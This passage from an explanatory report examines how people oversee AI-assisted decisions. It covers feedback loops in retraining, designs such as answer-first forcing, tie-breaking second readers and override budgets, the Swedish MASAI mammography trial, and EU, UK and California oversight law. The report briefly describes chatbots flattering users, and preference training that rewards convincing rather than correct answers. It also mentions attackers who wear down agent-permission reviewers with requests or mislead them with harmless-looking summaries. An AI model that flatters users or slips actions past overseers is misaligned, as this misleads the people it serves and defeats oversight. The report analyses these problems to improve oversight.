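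When the researchers assumed that half of the false alarms, chosen at random, never became labels, the model held up better than when they halved the false-alarm rate by raising the threshold. Raising the threshold removes only borderline alarms, while a random half also includes some high-confidence ones. Doctors who catch some errors of every kind could therefore protect the training data better than a higher threshold would. But this assumes that they catch high-confidence errors as often as borderline ones, and people who defer to the model when its confidence is high are less likely to catch the high-confidence errors.

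These are simulations with simple rules about what doctors do. *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of how clinical AI systems deteriorate after launch, names this kind of feedback as a complication but does not model it. Outside medicine, Adam and colleagues cite Malik's analysis of Zillow, an American property website that publishes estimates of home values. Its estimates amplified errors in house prices, particularly when they were too high. Presumably buyers and sellers took an inflated estimate as a guide, and the sale price then seemed to confirm it.

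A tool that starts without a bias can also develop one. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates such a recommendation system. Each recommendation makes a positive response more likely, and each decision not to recommend makes one less likely. After enough retraining, the system's estimates of what people actually like are wrong, in opposite directions for two groups.

### Tools that change the people who correct them

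A tool's errors can also spread to the people who are supposed to correct it. Glickman and Sharot gave their biased AI to a new group of 50 participants. Practice had removed the participants' own slight tendency to see sadness, and in the blocks before the AI was introduced they called 49.9% of the sets "more sad". They then judged 300 more sets, each time answering before they saw the AI's answer. The share of these answers that were "more sad" rose to 56% on average and 61% in the last block, because the participants had learned the AI's bias.

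This did not happen when participants saw answers from other people, who were less biased than the AI. Participants also changed their minds more often when they disagreed with the AI (33% of the time) than when they disagreed with a person (11%).

In a second task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. An algorithm that always overestimated made them overestimate too, while an accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. The two algorithms influenced them about equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more. An operator who has picked up a tool's bias may therefore not realise she needs to correct for it.

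The researchers stopped after one round, without retraining the AI on the newly biased participants' answers, so the experiment shows each step of the loop but not how far it would go. The participants also had only half a second to judge each face, which left them little to rely on besides the AI, whereas a doctor with the patient in front of her may resist its bias for longer. Still, the result weakens a common argument for keeping operators, that they provide fresh human judgement for the tool to learn from.

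### Raters who can't tell which answer is right

Developers of language models depend on human labels in a similar way. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to write answers that this second model scores highly. Because each label records a rater's preference, it is only as reliable as that rater's ability to recognise a right answer, which may be poor if the question is about tax law or a long computer program.

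Suppose raters can tell which answer is right in 20% of pairs, and in the rest they pick the more convincing one. If the right answer is more convincing in 40% of the remaining pairs, raters choose it in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52% of all pairs. A model trained on these choices learns a good deal about being convincing but almost nothing about being right. If that share is only 30% instead of 40%, raters choose the right answer in 44% of all pairs, so the ratings favour wrong answers overall.

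People may reward flattery. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a study by Cheng and colleagues, published in Science in 2026, which found that leading chatbots often flattered their users. Flattering answers made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a quarrel, but people trusted and preferred the chatbots that flattered them. A developer that trained a model on such preferences would reward it for bad advice. The study measured users' reactions to the answers, so it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from training on people's ratings.

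Hiring more raters solves this problem only if they are misled by different things. Ten raters who all prefer a confident tone will choose the same wrong answer if it sounds more confident than the right one.

### Learning from outcomes instead of decisions

The obvious remedy for copied errors is to train the tool on outcomes rather than on people's decisions. The strawberry system can learn from sales and waste, and a recruitment tool can learn from how well people did the job.

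This works well for strawberries, but many outcomes are missing, late or affected by the decision. A bank doesn't know whether refused applicants would have repaid, and a recruiter may wait years to learn whether someone was a good hire. An outcome can also measure the wrong thing, as when arrests are used to measure crime.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in some missing outcomes by treating experts' decisions as correct where they consistently agree. This barely changed how well the model predicted known outcomes, but could greatly change its predictions for cases where the outcome was unknown. The paper acknowledges the risk that experts agree because they share a misconception. In the lending example, the tool would learn to treat the officers' consistent refusals in the despised district as correct.

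For medicine, Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that predict what would happen to a patient under each possible treatment. Such a model could distinguish "will die" from "will die without the machine". Building one requires either data from randomised trials or the assumption that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. That assumption is often doubtful, because doctors treat patients differently for reasons they never write down.

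### Independent raters and logged reasons

When no outcome is available, several people can label the same case. If three raters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. But if every rater mislabels the same 10% of cases, adding more raters cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 90%.

Raters who have all seen the tool's answer are not independent, because it has influenced all of them. Adam and colleagues suggest recording a doctor's opinion just before the prediction appears and again just after. The difference measures how much the tool influenced her, and the hospital can leave unreliable cases out of the training data. They would record both opinions only for a random sample of patients, because asking every time would disrupt the work.

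Logged reasons help show what needs correcting. If the manager cuts an order and writes that the cold store is half full, head office should add that limit to the constraints. If she raises an order because last week's tills were broken, somebody should correct the sales figures. If she thinks that empty shelves drive away customers, the objective may need to change. The system should not simply learn to copy her order in any of these cases.

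However, a stated reason may be an excuse. Many of the aluminium salespeople told the researchers that the tool might be useful for others, but their own clients were "different". If everyone logs "special client", the reasons are useless for retraining. A log is most useful when it contains something another person can check, such as the date of a festival.

### Cases set aside at random

A randomised holdout is a small, randomly chosen share of cases that the organisation handles differently to get clean data. Operators could decide some of these cases without seeing the tool's recommendation, and in others the organisation could apply the recommendation unchanged, as when Zalando blocked its managers' discounts. A bank could approve a few applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repay. In the example, 30% of them wouldn't, and the bank would have to accept those losses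 to get the information.

A holdout also has to be large enough. If an organisation sets aside 5% of 1,000 cases, it has 50. For a tool that is right 90% of the time, an accuracy estimate from 50 cases has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish 90% from 86%. With 40,000 cases, the same 5% is 2,000 cases, and the margin is about 1.3 points.

Some decisions, such as whether a court jails someone, can't be made at random to improve the data. Hospitals can randomly choose which wards use a model, and Balcarcel and colleagues recommend doing so where it is feasible. But they warn that such trials are expensive and sometimes unethical, and can take so many years that the model is out of date before the results arrive.

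### Checking overrides before retraining

An organisation can also have someone check the overrides before they become training data. In the 1,000-case example, an expert who judged all 140 overrides correctly would replace 90 wrong labels and raise the number of correct ones from 860 to 950. The labels would then be more accurate than the tool's own outputs.

The remaining 50 wrong labels are harder to find because they are among the 860 recommendations that the operator approved. A random sample of 100 approvals would contain about six of them, enough to show that there is a problem, but finding all 50 would mean judging all 860 cases again. The person who checks should not know what the tool recommended, or she may approve the same errors for the same reasons.

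Software can do only part of this work. Adam and colleagues tested three ways to pick out corrupted labels automatically. On credit data, none of them did better than chance at finding the labels that the model itself had corrupted. On the hospital records, a cruder rule worked best. It left out every new case in which the model had predicted death, and so discarded many correct labels along with the wrong ones.

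Ordinary performance monitoring may also miss the decline. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* found that a common accuracy measure, which scores how well a model ranks patients by risk, was misleading when such feedback was present. It recommends tracking the false alarm rate. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) simulated doctors who trusted a failing model to different degrees. In one setting, the failure took much longer to detect when doctors trusted the model more, but in another, trust made little difference.

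An organisation can test the retrained tool on cases that were reliably labelled before the launch, because neither the tool nor its operators' overrides have influenced those labels. In the example with career gaps, the retrained tool would score 92% against the operator's decisions but only about 78% on such a set. The organisation can also keep old cases in the training data. In Adam and colleagues' simulations, frequent retraining did much less harm when the original data stayed in the training set than when new records gradually replaced them. But old data become outdated as customers, patients and treatments change, so the organisation has to keep paying people to label new cases without the tool's help.

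## Which ways of working let people add what the system lacks?

The most promising ways of working either divide the cases between person and tool or keep their judgements separate until both have answered. Explaining the tool's advice or making operators think harder about it has helped less. A few other designs, such as asking operators for facts the tool lacks, seem plausible but have little direct evidence.

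### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick decision so that the person has to think about the case. Doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice.

In their online experiment, 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion and an explanation appeared at once. In the three forcing versions, participants had to answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient:

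| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, participants followed it 64% of the time without forcing and 48% with forcing. That is an improvement, but people with no AI still did much better on these meals. Forcing also made almost no difference to overall accuracy. The AI was right about three-quarters of the meals, so the averages imply that participants' accuracy on the meals it got right was roughly 72% without forcing and 67% with it. Forcing may simply have made people follow the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong.

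Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that did most to stop them following wrong advice. Forcing also helped some people more than others. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, it raised accuracy on the AI's errors from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work. Among the others, accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

In the heart-sound experiment described earlier, Schlicker and colleagues found no overall benefit from forcing participants to answer before they saw the AI's recommendation. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, those who answered first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Each group had only 24 people, so this is weak evidence that forcing does harm. But those who answered first would have scored higher in that block if they had kept their first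 answers. Answering first makes a doctor form her own opinion, but she can still abandon it if she trusts the AI more than herself.

### A second person to settle disagreements

Another option is to stop asking the operator to judge the AI's advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examine a workflow in which a person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's advice.

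The imaginary hospital from earlier, where the tool is right 90% of the time and doctors 80%, shows why this could work. In 100 patients, the doctor and the tool are both right about 72 and disagree about 26. If a second doctor is right about 80% of those 26, the total rises to about 93, compared with 90 for the tool alone. The second doctor needs to be good at diagnosis, but not at spotting bad advice.

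Berger and colleagues tested the workflow on ten datasets from earlier experiments, with more than 41,000 judgements on skin cancer, deepfakes, hotel reviews and other subjects. The workflow was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten, by an average of 4.45 percentage points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

The gain came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who saw the AI's advice switched to the right answer in 34% of these cases, while the second person agreed with the AI in 71%. The workflow did worse when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. People who saw the advice kept their right answer 80% of the time, but the second person supported it 47% of the time, presumably because people often make the same mistakes as an AI.

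If the hospital's doctors behaved like the people in these datasets, they would make about 85 correct diagnoses in 100 with ordinary advice and about 89 with the new workflow. The tool alone would make 90. So the workflow narrows the gap but doesn't guarantee that doctors and the tool together will do better than either alone. A hospital mainly concerned with avoiding the tool's rare, dangerous errors might reasonably prefer ordinary advice.

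The workflow also needs more staff. A second person had to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so some of the gain may come from the extra labour. Results were worse than with ordinary advice when this tie-breaker was weak, so hospitals could use junior doctors for the first answer and senior ones for disagreements. The workflow did worse than AI advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons, all on hotel reviews, a task people could barely do on their own (51% correct).

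Berger and colleagues combined answers that people had already given, so nobody has yet seen how the workflow performs in these settings day to day. In a real hospital, the second doctor would know that a colleague and the AI had disagreed on every case that reached her.

### Explanations that change which errors people make

An explanation could help an operator notice that a tool has used the wrong evidence. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested this by asking people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Everyone received the same AI recommendations, whose errors tended to follow gender stereotypes. One group saw highlights on gendered words such as "she", another saw them on relevant words such as "research", and a third saw no highlights.

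The highlights made no significant difference to accuracy. Gallaga's summary for the University of Texas, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, reports that participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when they saw gendered words highlighted than when they saw relevant words highlighted. These extra overrides were no more accurate than the others.

Participants who saw the gendered words classified more women as professors, whether or not those women were professors. Those who saw relevant words accepted more stereotyped recommendations, including wrong ones. The gap between the error rates for men and women therefore shrank in the first group and grew in the second. The explanations only changed which mistakes participants made, but an employer that looked at this gap alone might conclude that they had helped its staff find the AI's mistakes.

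Explaining a biased AI's predictions may not help doctors make better diagnoses. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment in which clinicians saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI. Their diagnoses were right 61.7% of the time when the AI's predictions came without explanations and 63.9% when they came with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

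Explanations of an AI's advice sometimes help. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of experiments on them, cites several in which people given explained advice outperformed both the AI alone and people working alone. In many others, explanations made people worse at judging when to rely on the AI. Even where accuracy rose, people may just have followed an accurate AI more often.

An explanation is most likely to help when the operator can check it more quickly than she could redo the work. Take the week when the supermarket's tills broke and the system recommended 11 trays of strawberries. If the screen shows "recorded sales were almost zero on Tuesday and Wednesday", the manager will probably recognise the fault. If it shows "recent sales 60%, weather 25%, season 15%", she has nothing to check. Operators probably also need to find out later whether the explanations they believed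 were sound, as the reanalysis of feedback suggested.

Explanations take time to read and can make a wrong answer more convincing. In the dermatology study, doctors gave up right answers because a cited source seemed to support the model's wrong one.

### Which cases should go to a person?

An organisation can also divide the cases, so that the tool decides some and a person decides the rest. This requires a referral threshold, the level of confidence below which the tool passes a case on. Suppose a tool is right about 900 cases in 1,000, and a person working without it is right about 80% of cases at every level of the tool's confidence:

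| Tool's confidence | Cases | Tool right | Person right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 600 | 588 (98%) | 480 (80%) |
| Medium | 250 | 210 (84%) | 200 (80%) |
| Low | 150 | 102 (68%) | 120 (80%) |

If the tool refers only the low-confidence cases, the total number of right answers rises from 900 to 918. If it refers the medium-confidence cases too, the total drops to 908 and the person has 250 more cases to decide. For accuracy alone, the best threshold is 80%, because below that the person is more likely to be right than the tool. But if an error costs £50 and a review costs £5, a review must raise the chance of a right answer by ten percentage points to pay for itself, which lowers the threshold to 70%.

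Pranav Rajpurkar, who leads a medical AI laboratory at Harvard Medical School, has proposed a similar approach for hospitals. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, AI would read the cases it is confident about and clinicians would handle the rest, consulting AI only when they are unsure. Microsoft has likewise argued that AI agents' actions should go to a human reviewer only when they are uncertain or high-impact.

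Referral fails if the cases that are hard for the tool are equally hard for people. If the person is right about only 64% of the low-confidence cases, referring them lowers the total to 894. Referral also misses the tool's confident errors. In the example, the tool is wrong about 12 cases in the top group, and nobody checks them. A broken till or a new scanner can make such errors much more common without lowering the tool's stated confidence. The organisation therefore also needs to refer a random sample of confident cases and any case affected by a known fault.

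### Mammograms in Sweden

The largest test of a redesigned workflow is the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. Lund University explains that in the trial, AI risk scores determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that about half of the 105,934 women in the trial had AI-supported screening. One radiologist read their mammograms if they scored 1 to 9 out of 10, and two read those that scored 10.

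The AI never cleared a woman by itself. It assigned the second radiologist to the women with the highest estimated risk of cancer, rather than to the cases where the AI was most uncertain.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They focused on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two rounds of screening. The interval cancer rate is a better test of screening than the number of cancers found, since screening can also find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, according to ReachMD's *AI-Supported Mammography Met Noninferiority For Interval Cancers* (2026).

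The 12% reduction in the headlines comes from this result, but it amounts to about 82 cancers compared with 93, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial was designed to show that the new workflow was not worse by more than a set margin, and it did.

The evidence that the radiologists missed fewer cancers is stronger. Screening with AI detected a significantly larger share of cancers (its sensitivity) than standard screening, which detected 73.8% according to epocrates. Both groups had the same specificity, correctly clearing 98.5% of women without cancer, so the gain did not come from more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed a 44% reduction in reading work, according to a Femtech Insider report on the manufacturer's announcement.

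MASAI changed the number of readers and added the AI's marks at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show what would happen if a hospital without double reading replaced its only radiologist with the AI. The workflow also depends on the AI's scores being accurate. If a fault gave low scores to women with cancer, only one radiologist would read their scans, and might look less carefully because the AI had found nothing.

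### A limited number of overrides

Most of these designs aim to improve the operator's judgement or give her the right cases. A company whose staff override out of habit might want to limit their overrides instead. It could use Zalando's ranking to block overrides that are forecast to lose money. An override budget is simpler, because it gives each operator a fixed number of overrides and lets her choose where to use them.

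Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, worked out how someone should use a limited number of overrides. Their example is a caseworker who normally follows a rule for allocating scarce housing but can sometimes depart from it to help a family who would benefit more. She should override the rule when the gain is larger than the value of saving the override for later.

Suppose she has one override left and two weeks to use it. Each week there is a 50% chance that an override would help, and when it does, it adds an average of 10 weeks of stable housing. In the second week she should use a leftover override for any gain, so saving it is worth 5 weeks on average. In the first week, she should therefore use it only for a gain of more than 5 weeks. If every useful override gains exactly 10 weeks, she should take the first opportunity. But if nine in ten gain 2 weeks and one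 in ten gains 82, the average is still 10, and she should pass up the 2-week gains in the first week.

Pokharel and colleagues prove that the best rate of overriding depends on how unequal the gains are, not on their overall size, so doubling every gain would leave that rate unchanged. They also examined homelessness records from St. Louis, where caseworkers shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when places in it had just become free. Overrides were most common on Mondays and early in the financial year, although staffing could explain that. These caseworkers had no fixed budget of overrides, so the records can't show whether having one would improve decisions.

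In the 1,000-case example, the operator made 140 overrides, 50 right and 90 wrong, and lowered accuracy from 90% to 86%. With a budget of 50 overrides and no idea which of hers were best, she would make about 18 right and 32 wrong, for an accuracy of 88.6%. If she could choose well enough to make 40 right and 10 wrong, accuracy would reach 93%. A budget limits the damage from poor overrides, but it raises accuracy above the tool's own 90% only if she knows which of her reasons for overriding are good.

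Managers can also run out of overrides when they still need them. If the tills break in three shops on the same day, an area manager with two overrides left has to approve an order she knows is wrong. Corrections of documented faults should therefore not count towards the limit.

### Asking for the fact instead of the answer

When the manager edits an order, she adds both a fact and her judgement of what it implies. She may be right that the tills broke but wrong about how many trays to order. The system could instead let her enter only the fact. She would report two days of missing sales, and the software would leave those days out of the forecast and return to about 19 trays. She would have no opportunity to add her usual safety margin.

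Some software for AI agents already works this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of human check in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. In one, the user only confirms a proposed action. In the other, called return of control, the operator can change the action's settings or add context before it goes ahead. This description of the product is not evidence that it leads to better decisions.

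Indirect evidence suggests that people can help by supplying facts the tool lacks and leaving the tool to combine them with the rest. In the studies that Grove and Meehl collected, formulas usually combined facts at least as well as professionals did. In several later studies, people helped most when they knew something that the tool did not.

The main drawback is that somebody has to build a field for the fact and a way to estimate its effect. This is easy for a till failure but harder for a street's first festival, which has no past sales to learn from. In that case, the manager could estimate the number of extra customers and leave the order to the optimiser. Some facts, such as a witness's manner in court, won't fit into any field, so the operator still needs a way to override the system. People may also enter false facts to get the output they want, so the form should ask for facts that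 someone else can check.

### Feedback, planted errors and time to check

Of the things reviewers need in any workflow, outcome feedback has the most evidence behind it, although the reanalysis that linked it to better results was correlational. Feedback may be more useful if reviewers record their own answer before they see the tool's. In a study by Vinas and colleagues, physicians saw every patient's outcome but failed to learn from it when an AI had classified the patients first.

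*Planted errors* are recommendations that the organisation knows to be wrong and mixes in with real ones. They give reviewers something to find when a tool is nearly always right, and they let the organisation measure what share of errors people catch. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using known-wrong cases in training, and an organisation could also insert them into everyday work. It would need many of them to get a precise estimate. If a reviewer catches 12 out of 20, the estimate of 60% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. With 200 planted errors across a department, the margin falls to about 7.

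This design can go wrong in several ways. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, which makes the check look better than it is. Reviewers might miss a planted error, which could then harm a patient unless the software stops it afterwards. And if reviewers learn that odd-looking recommendations are usually tests, they may start to reject good recommendations too. The organisation should therefore also plant recommendations that look strange but are right, and count how many of them reviewers override.

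*Workload limits* give people enough time to check decisions. A benefits officer who receives 420 cases in a seven-hour day has one minute for each. If a proper check takes four minutes, she can do only 105. Her office could hire three more people, or it could send her 105 well-chosen cases and record the other 315 as unchecked, which would be more honest than recording all 420 as approved.

Users of AI agents have the same problem because, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out, an agent that asks for permission makes its user an overseer. Attackers could exploit this by wearing reviewers down with requests or misleading them with harmless-looking summaries, according to Google DeepMind work cited in the Singapore Consensus.

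Giving reviewers time won't help if they are penalised for using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that overriding the system shouldn't harm a reviewer's career when an employer measures how many cases people finish. Otherwise, an override that takes ten minutes to justify would count against the reviewer who made it.

*Practice without the tool* might slow the loss of skill that the colonoscopy study suggested. Schlicker and colleagues note that making doctors assess each case before they see the AI's answer might have the same effect, though it takes longer. If doctors worked without AI one day a month, the hospital could also see whether their unaided performance was declining, but patients that day would lose any benefit of the AI. Practice on recorded cases avoids this loss, although it can't maintain a manual skill such as handling a colonoscope.

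Some failures are too hard for any individual to notice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to spot a failing system because they can monitor many cases together. In the earlier example of a declining AI, the doctor's rate of disagreement with it rises from 26% to 44%, which she can easily miss in ten cases. A hospital that pools 500 cases would see about 220 disagreements instead of 130, a far larger increase than chance would produce. The hospital can make this comparison only if doctors record their own answers before seeing the AI's, so cognitive forcing on a sample of cases may be worth the time even if it doesn't improve those decisions.

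### Matching the design to the cause of failure

| Cause of failure | Design that addresses it | Strength of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The operator accepts advice without thinking about the case | Cognitive forcing, such as answering first | Mixed: fewer people followed wrong advice in one experiment, but forcing did not help in another |
| The operator can't tell right advice from wrong | Separate answers, with a second person to settle disagreements | Moderate: better than advice in ten datasets, but only in simulation |
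| The operator can't see what a recommendation depends on | Explanations that she can check quickly | Weak: results conflict, and many explanations don't help |
| Reviewers spend too much time on cases where they add little | Referral, or a second reader only for selected cases | Strong for breast screening, from one large randomised trial; weaker elsewhere |
| The operator overrides out of habit | Override budget or filter | Budgets: a mathematical model. Filters: field experiments at one company |
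| The operator knows a fact but misjudges what it implies | Ask for the fact and recalculate | Indirect |
| The operator never learns which overrides were wrong | Outcome feedback | Suggestive, but correlational |
| Errors are too rare to hold people's attention | Planted errors | Recommended for training; effect in everyday work uncertain |
| The operator has too little time, or suffers for overriding | Workload limits and no penalty for justified overrides | Plausible; the right limit depends on the task |
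| Skills fade | Regular practice without the tool | Uncertain, as is the size of the loss |
| The tool gets worse and nobody notices | Central monitoring of disagreements | Sound statistically, if operators answer independently |

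## What does the law ask of the overseer, and who is blamed?

Most of the recent rules call for a person who is able and allowed to change an AI-assisted decision, but they don't make organisations measure how many errors that person catches. When a serious error gets through, the person closest to it may be blamed for problems that began with the system's designers or her managers.

A rule on human oversight can require the overseer to be present, to be able to spot errors, or to have the authority to correct them, or it can require that decisions improve. The benefits officer in the previous section had one minute for each of 420 cases. She was present and may have had the authority to reject any recommendation, but she didn't have time to check most of them, and nobody knows how many errors she missed.

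### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's oversight rules cover systems the law classes as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include stand-alone systems for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and systems built into products such as medical devices. The strawberry order is in neither group.

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under the text on the European Commission's page *Article 14*, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

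- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions,
- remain aware of automation bias,
- interpret the output correctly,
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output,
- stop the system safely.

These provisions require overseers to have ability and authority. They are one-sided, because automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and the list omits algorithm aversion and wrong overrides. Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but wrong overrides can threaten these too, as when a doctor rejects a correct diagnosis.

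The duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias falls on the provider. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the duty is hard to enforce. A provider that puts a warning on the screen can't stop a hospital from giving a doctor 15 seconds per scan. An inspector would also struggle to tell whether the doctor had taken the warning in or just clicked it away.

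Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for instance from camera footage. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must verify it separately. The second check may add little if the same blurred picture misleads both. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for the police, border control, migration and asylum.

Under the text on the European Commission's page *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The benefits officer could argue that one minute per case isn't the necessary support, although the article sets no minimum time. As adopted in 2024, Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.

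Neither article sets a share of errors that overseers must catch or requires deployers to measure it. An authority could still argue that people who miss nearly all of a system's errors aren't "effectively" overseeing it. The evidence that companies now have ready is much weaker than a measured catch rate. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart, which shows little more than who is supposed to be present, and assume that it is enough.

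None of these duties applies yet. The rules were due to cover stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July, postponed this. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

### When a score is already a decision

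Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, has been in force for longer. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

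Because of the word "solely", an organisation seemingly could avoid the rule by adding an employee who signs whatever the software produces. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, expect most uses of AI to involve some person and so fall outside this protection.

A German case has narrowed that way out. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a credit agency, had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

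In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant a loan. If the score had been only a preparatory step, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain a decision it hadn't made and the lender couldn't have explained a score it hadn't calculated. Under the ruling, scoring of this kind is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The Court left it to the German court to check whether German law provides one.

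The Court relied on the German court's finding that lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The judgment gives no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. As with approvals of an AI agent's requests, a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that nobody checked.

A lender that feared this rule might tell its staff to disagree with its scores more often. But overriding an accurate score at random would introduce far more errors than it corrected, and a court might well not regard random overrides as real human judgement.

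The judgment also leaves open how much an employee must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated when an organisation calculates its own scores. The Court was worried about a gap between two companies, which doesn't exist when a bank's employee reviews the bank's own score.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, but according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, they were still under negotiation after the AI Omnibus had passed.

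### "Meaningful" involvement in Britain

British law now addresses employees who approve every automated decision put to them. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision results from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act does not define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations on which cases count as meaningful involvement.

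The Act uses a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An intelligence officer who had a reject button but never used it would pass this test, though the same button might not be enough in a welfare office.

An organisation that fails the "meaningful" test hasn't necessarily broken the law. It can usually automate the decision fully, with no human review beforehand, if it tells people about the decision, lets them comment on and contest it, and provides human intervention when they ask. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, describing this approach as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".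 Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

These provisions have been fully in force since 5 February 2026, but organisations still lack settled guidance. On 31 March, the ICO published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) as a draft for consultation. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* advises employers that the reviewer must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome. In a draft impact assessment in May, the ICO (2026) mentioned evidence that organisations were implementing meaningful involvement inconsistently.

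### California's "No Robo Bosses" bill

California's Legislature has passed SB 947, a bill that would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline workers. Employers who rely primarily on such a system would have further duties, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, an article on the California Senate's website, reports that a person would have to review and corroborate the decision, and that workers could ask for the data behind it.

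To corroborate a decision, a manager presumably needs evidence besides the score. Suppose the software recommends firing a warehouse worker because she scanned too few parcels last week. Rereading that figure corroborates nothing, but the manager could check the maintenance records and find that her scanner was broken for two days, which is information the software didn't have. But an employer could try to avoid the review by claiming that the score was only one factor among several.

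Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version, SB 7. Fisher Phillips' *Employer Guide to California's New Workplace Laws Coming in 2026* reports that he found it too broad, duplicative of existing rules and potentially harmful to businesses. The new bill, SB 947, passed its final vote by 28 to 10 on 31 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026). California Employment Law Report's *2027's Potential New Employment Laws Are Sitting on Governor Newsom's Desk* (2026) explains that Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto it, and that bills he signed take effect on 1 January 2027 unless they set another date. The California Senate says the labour commissioner, the state attorney general or local prosecutors would enforce it.

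### Does anyone have to prove that oversight works?

| Rule | What it asks of the person | Proof that she catches errors | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Ability and authority | No fixed measure | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | At least presence; how much more is unsettled | None | In force |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | "Meaningful" involvement, or availability after the decision | None | Fully in force since February 2026 |
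| California's SB 947 | An active review, if the tool is the main basis | None among its main duties | Passed on 31 August 2026; governor's decision due by 30 September |

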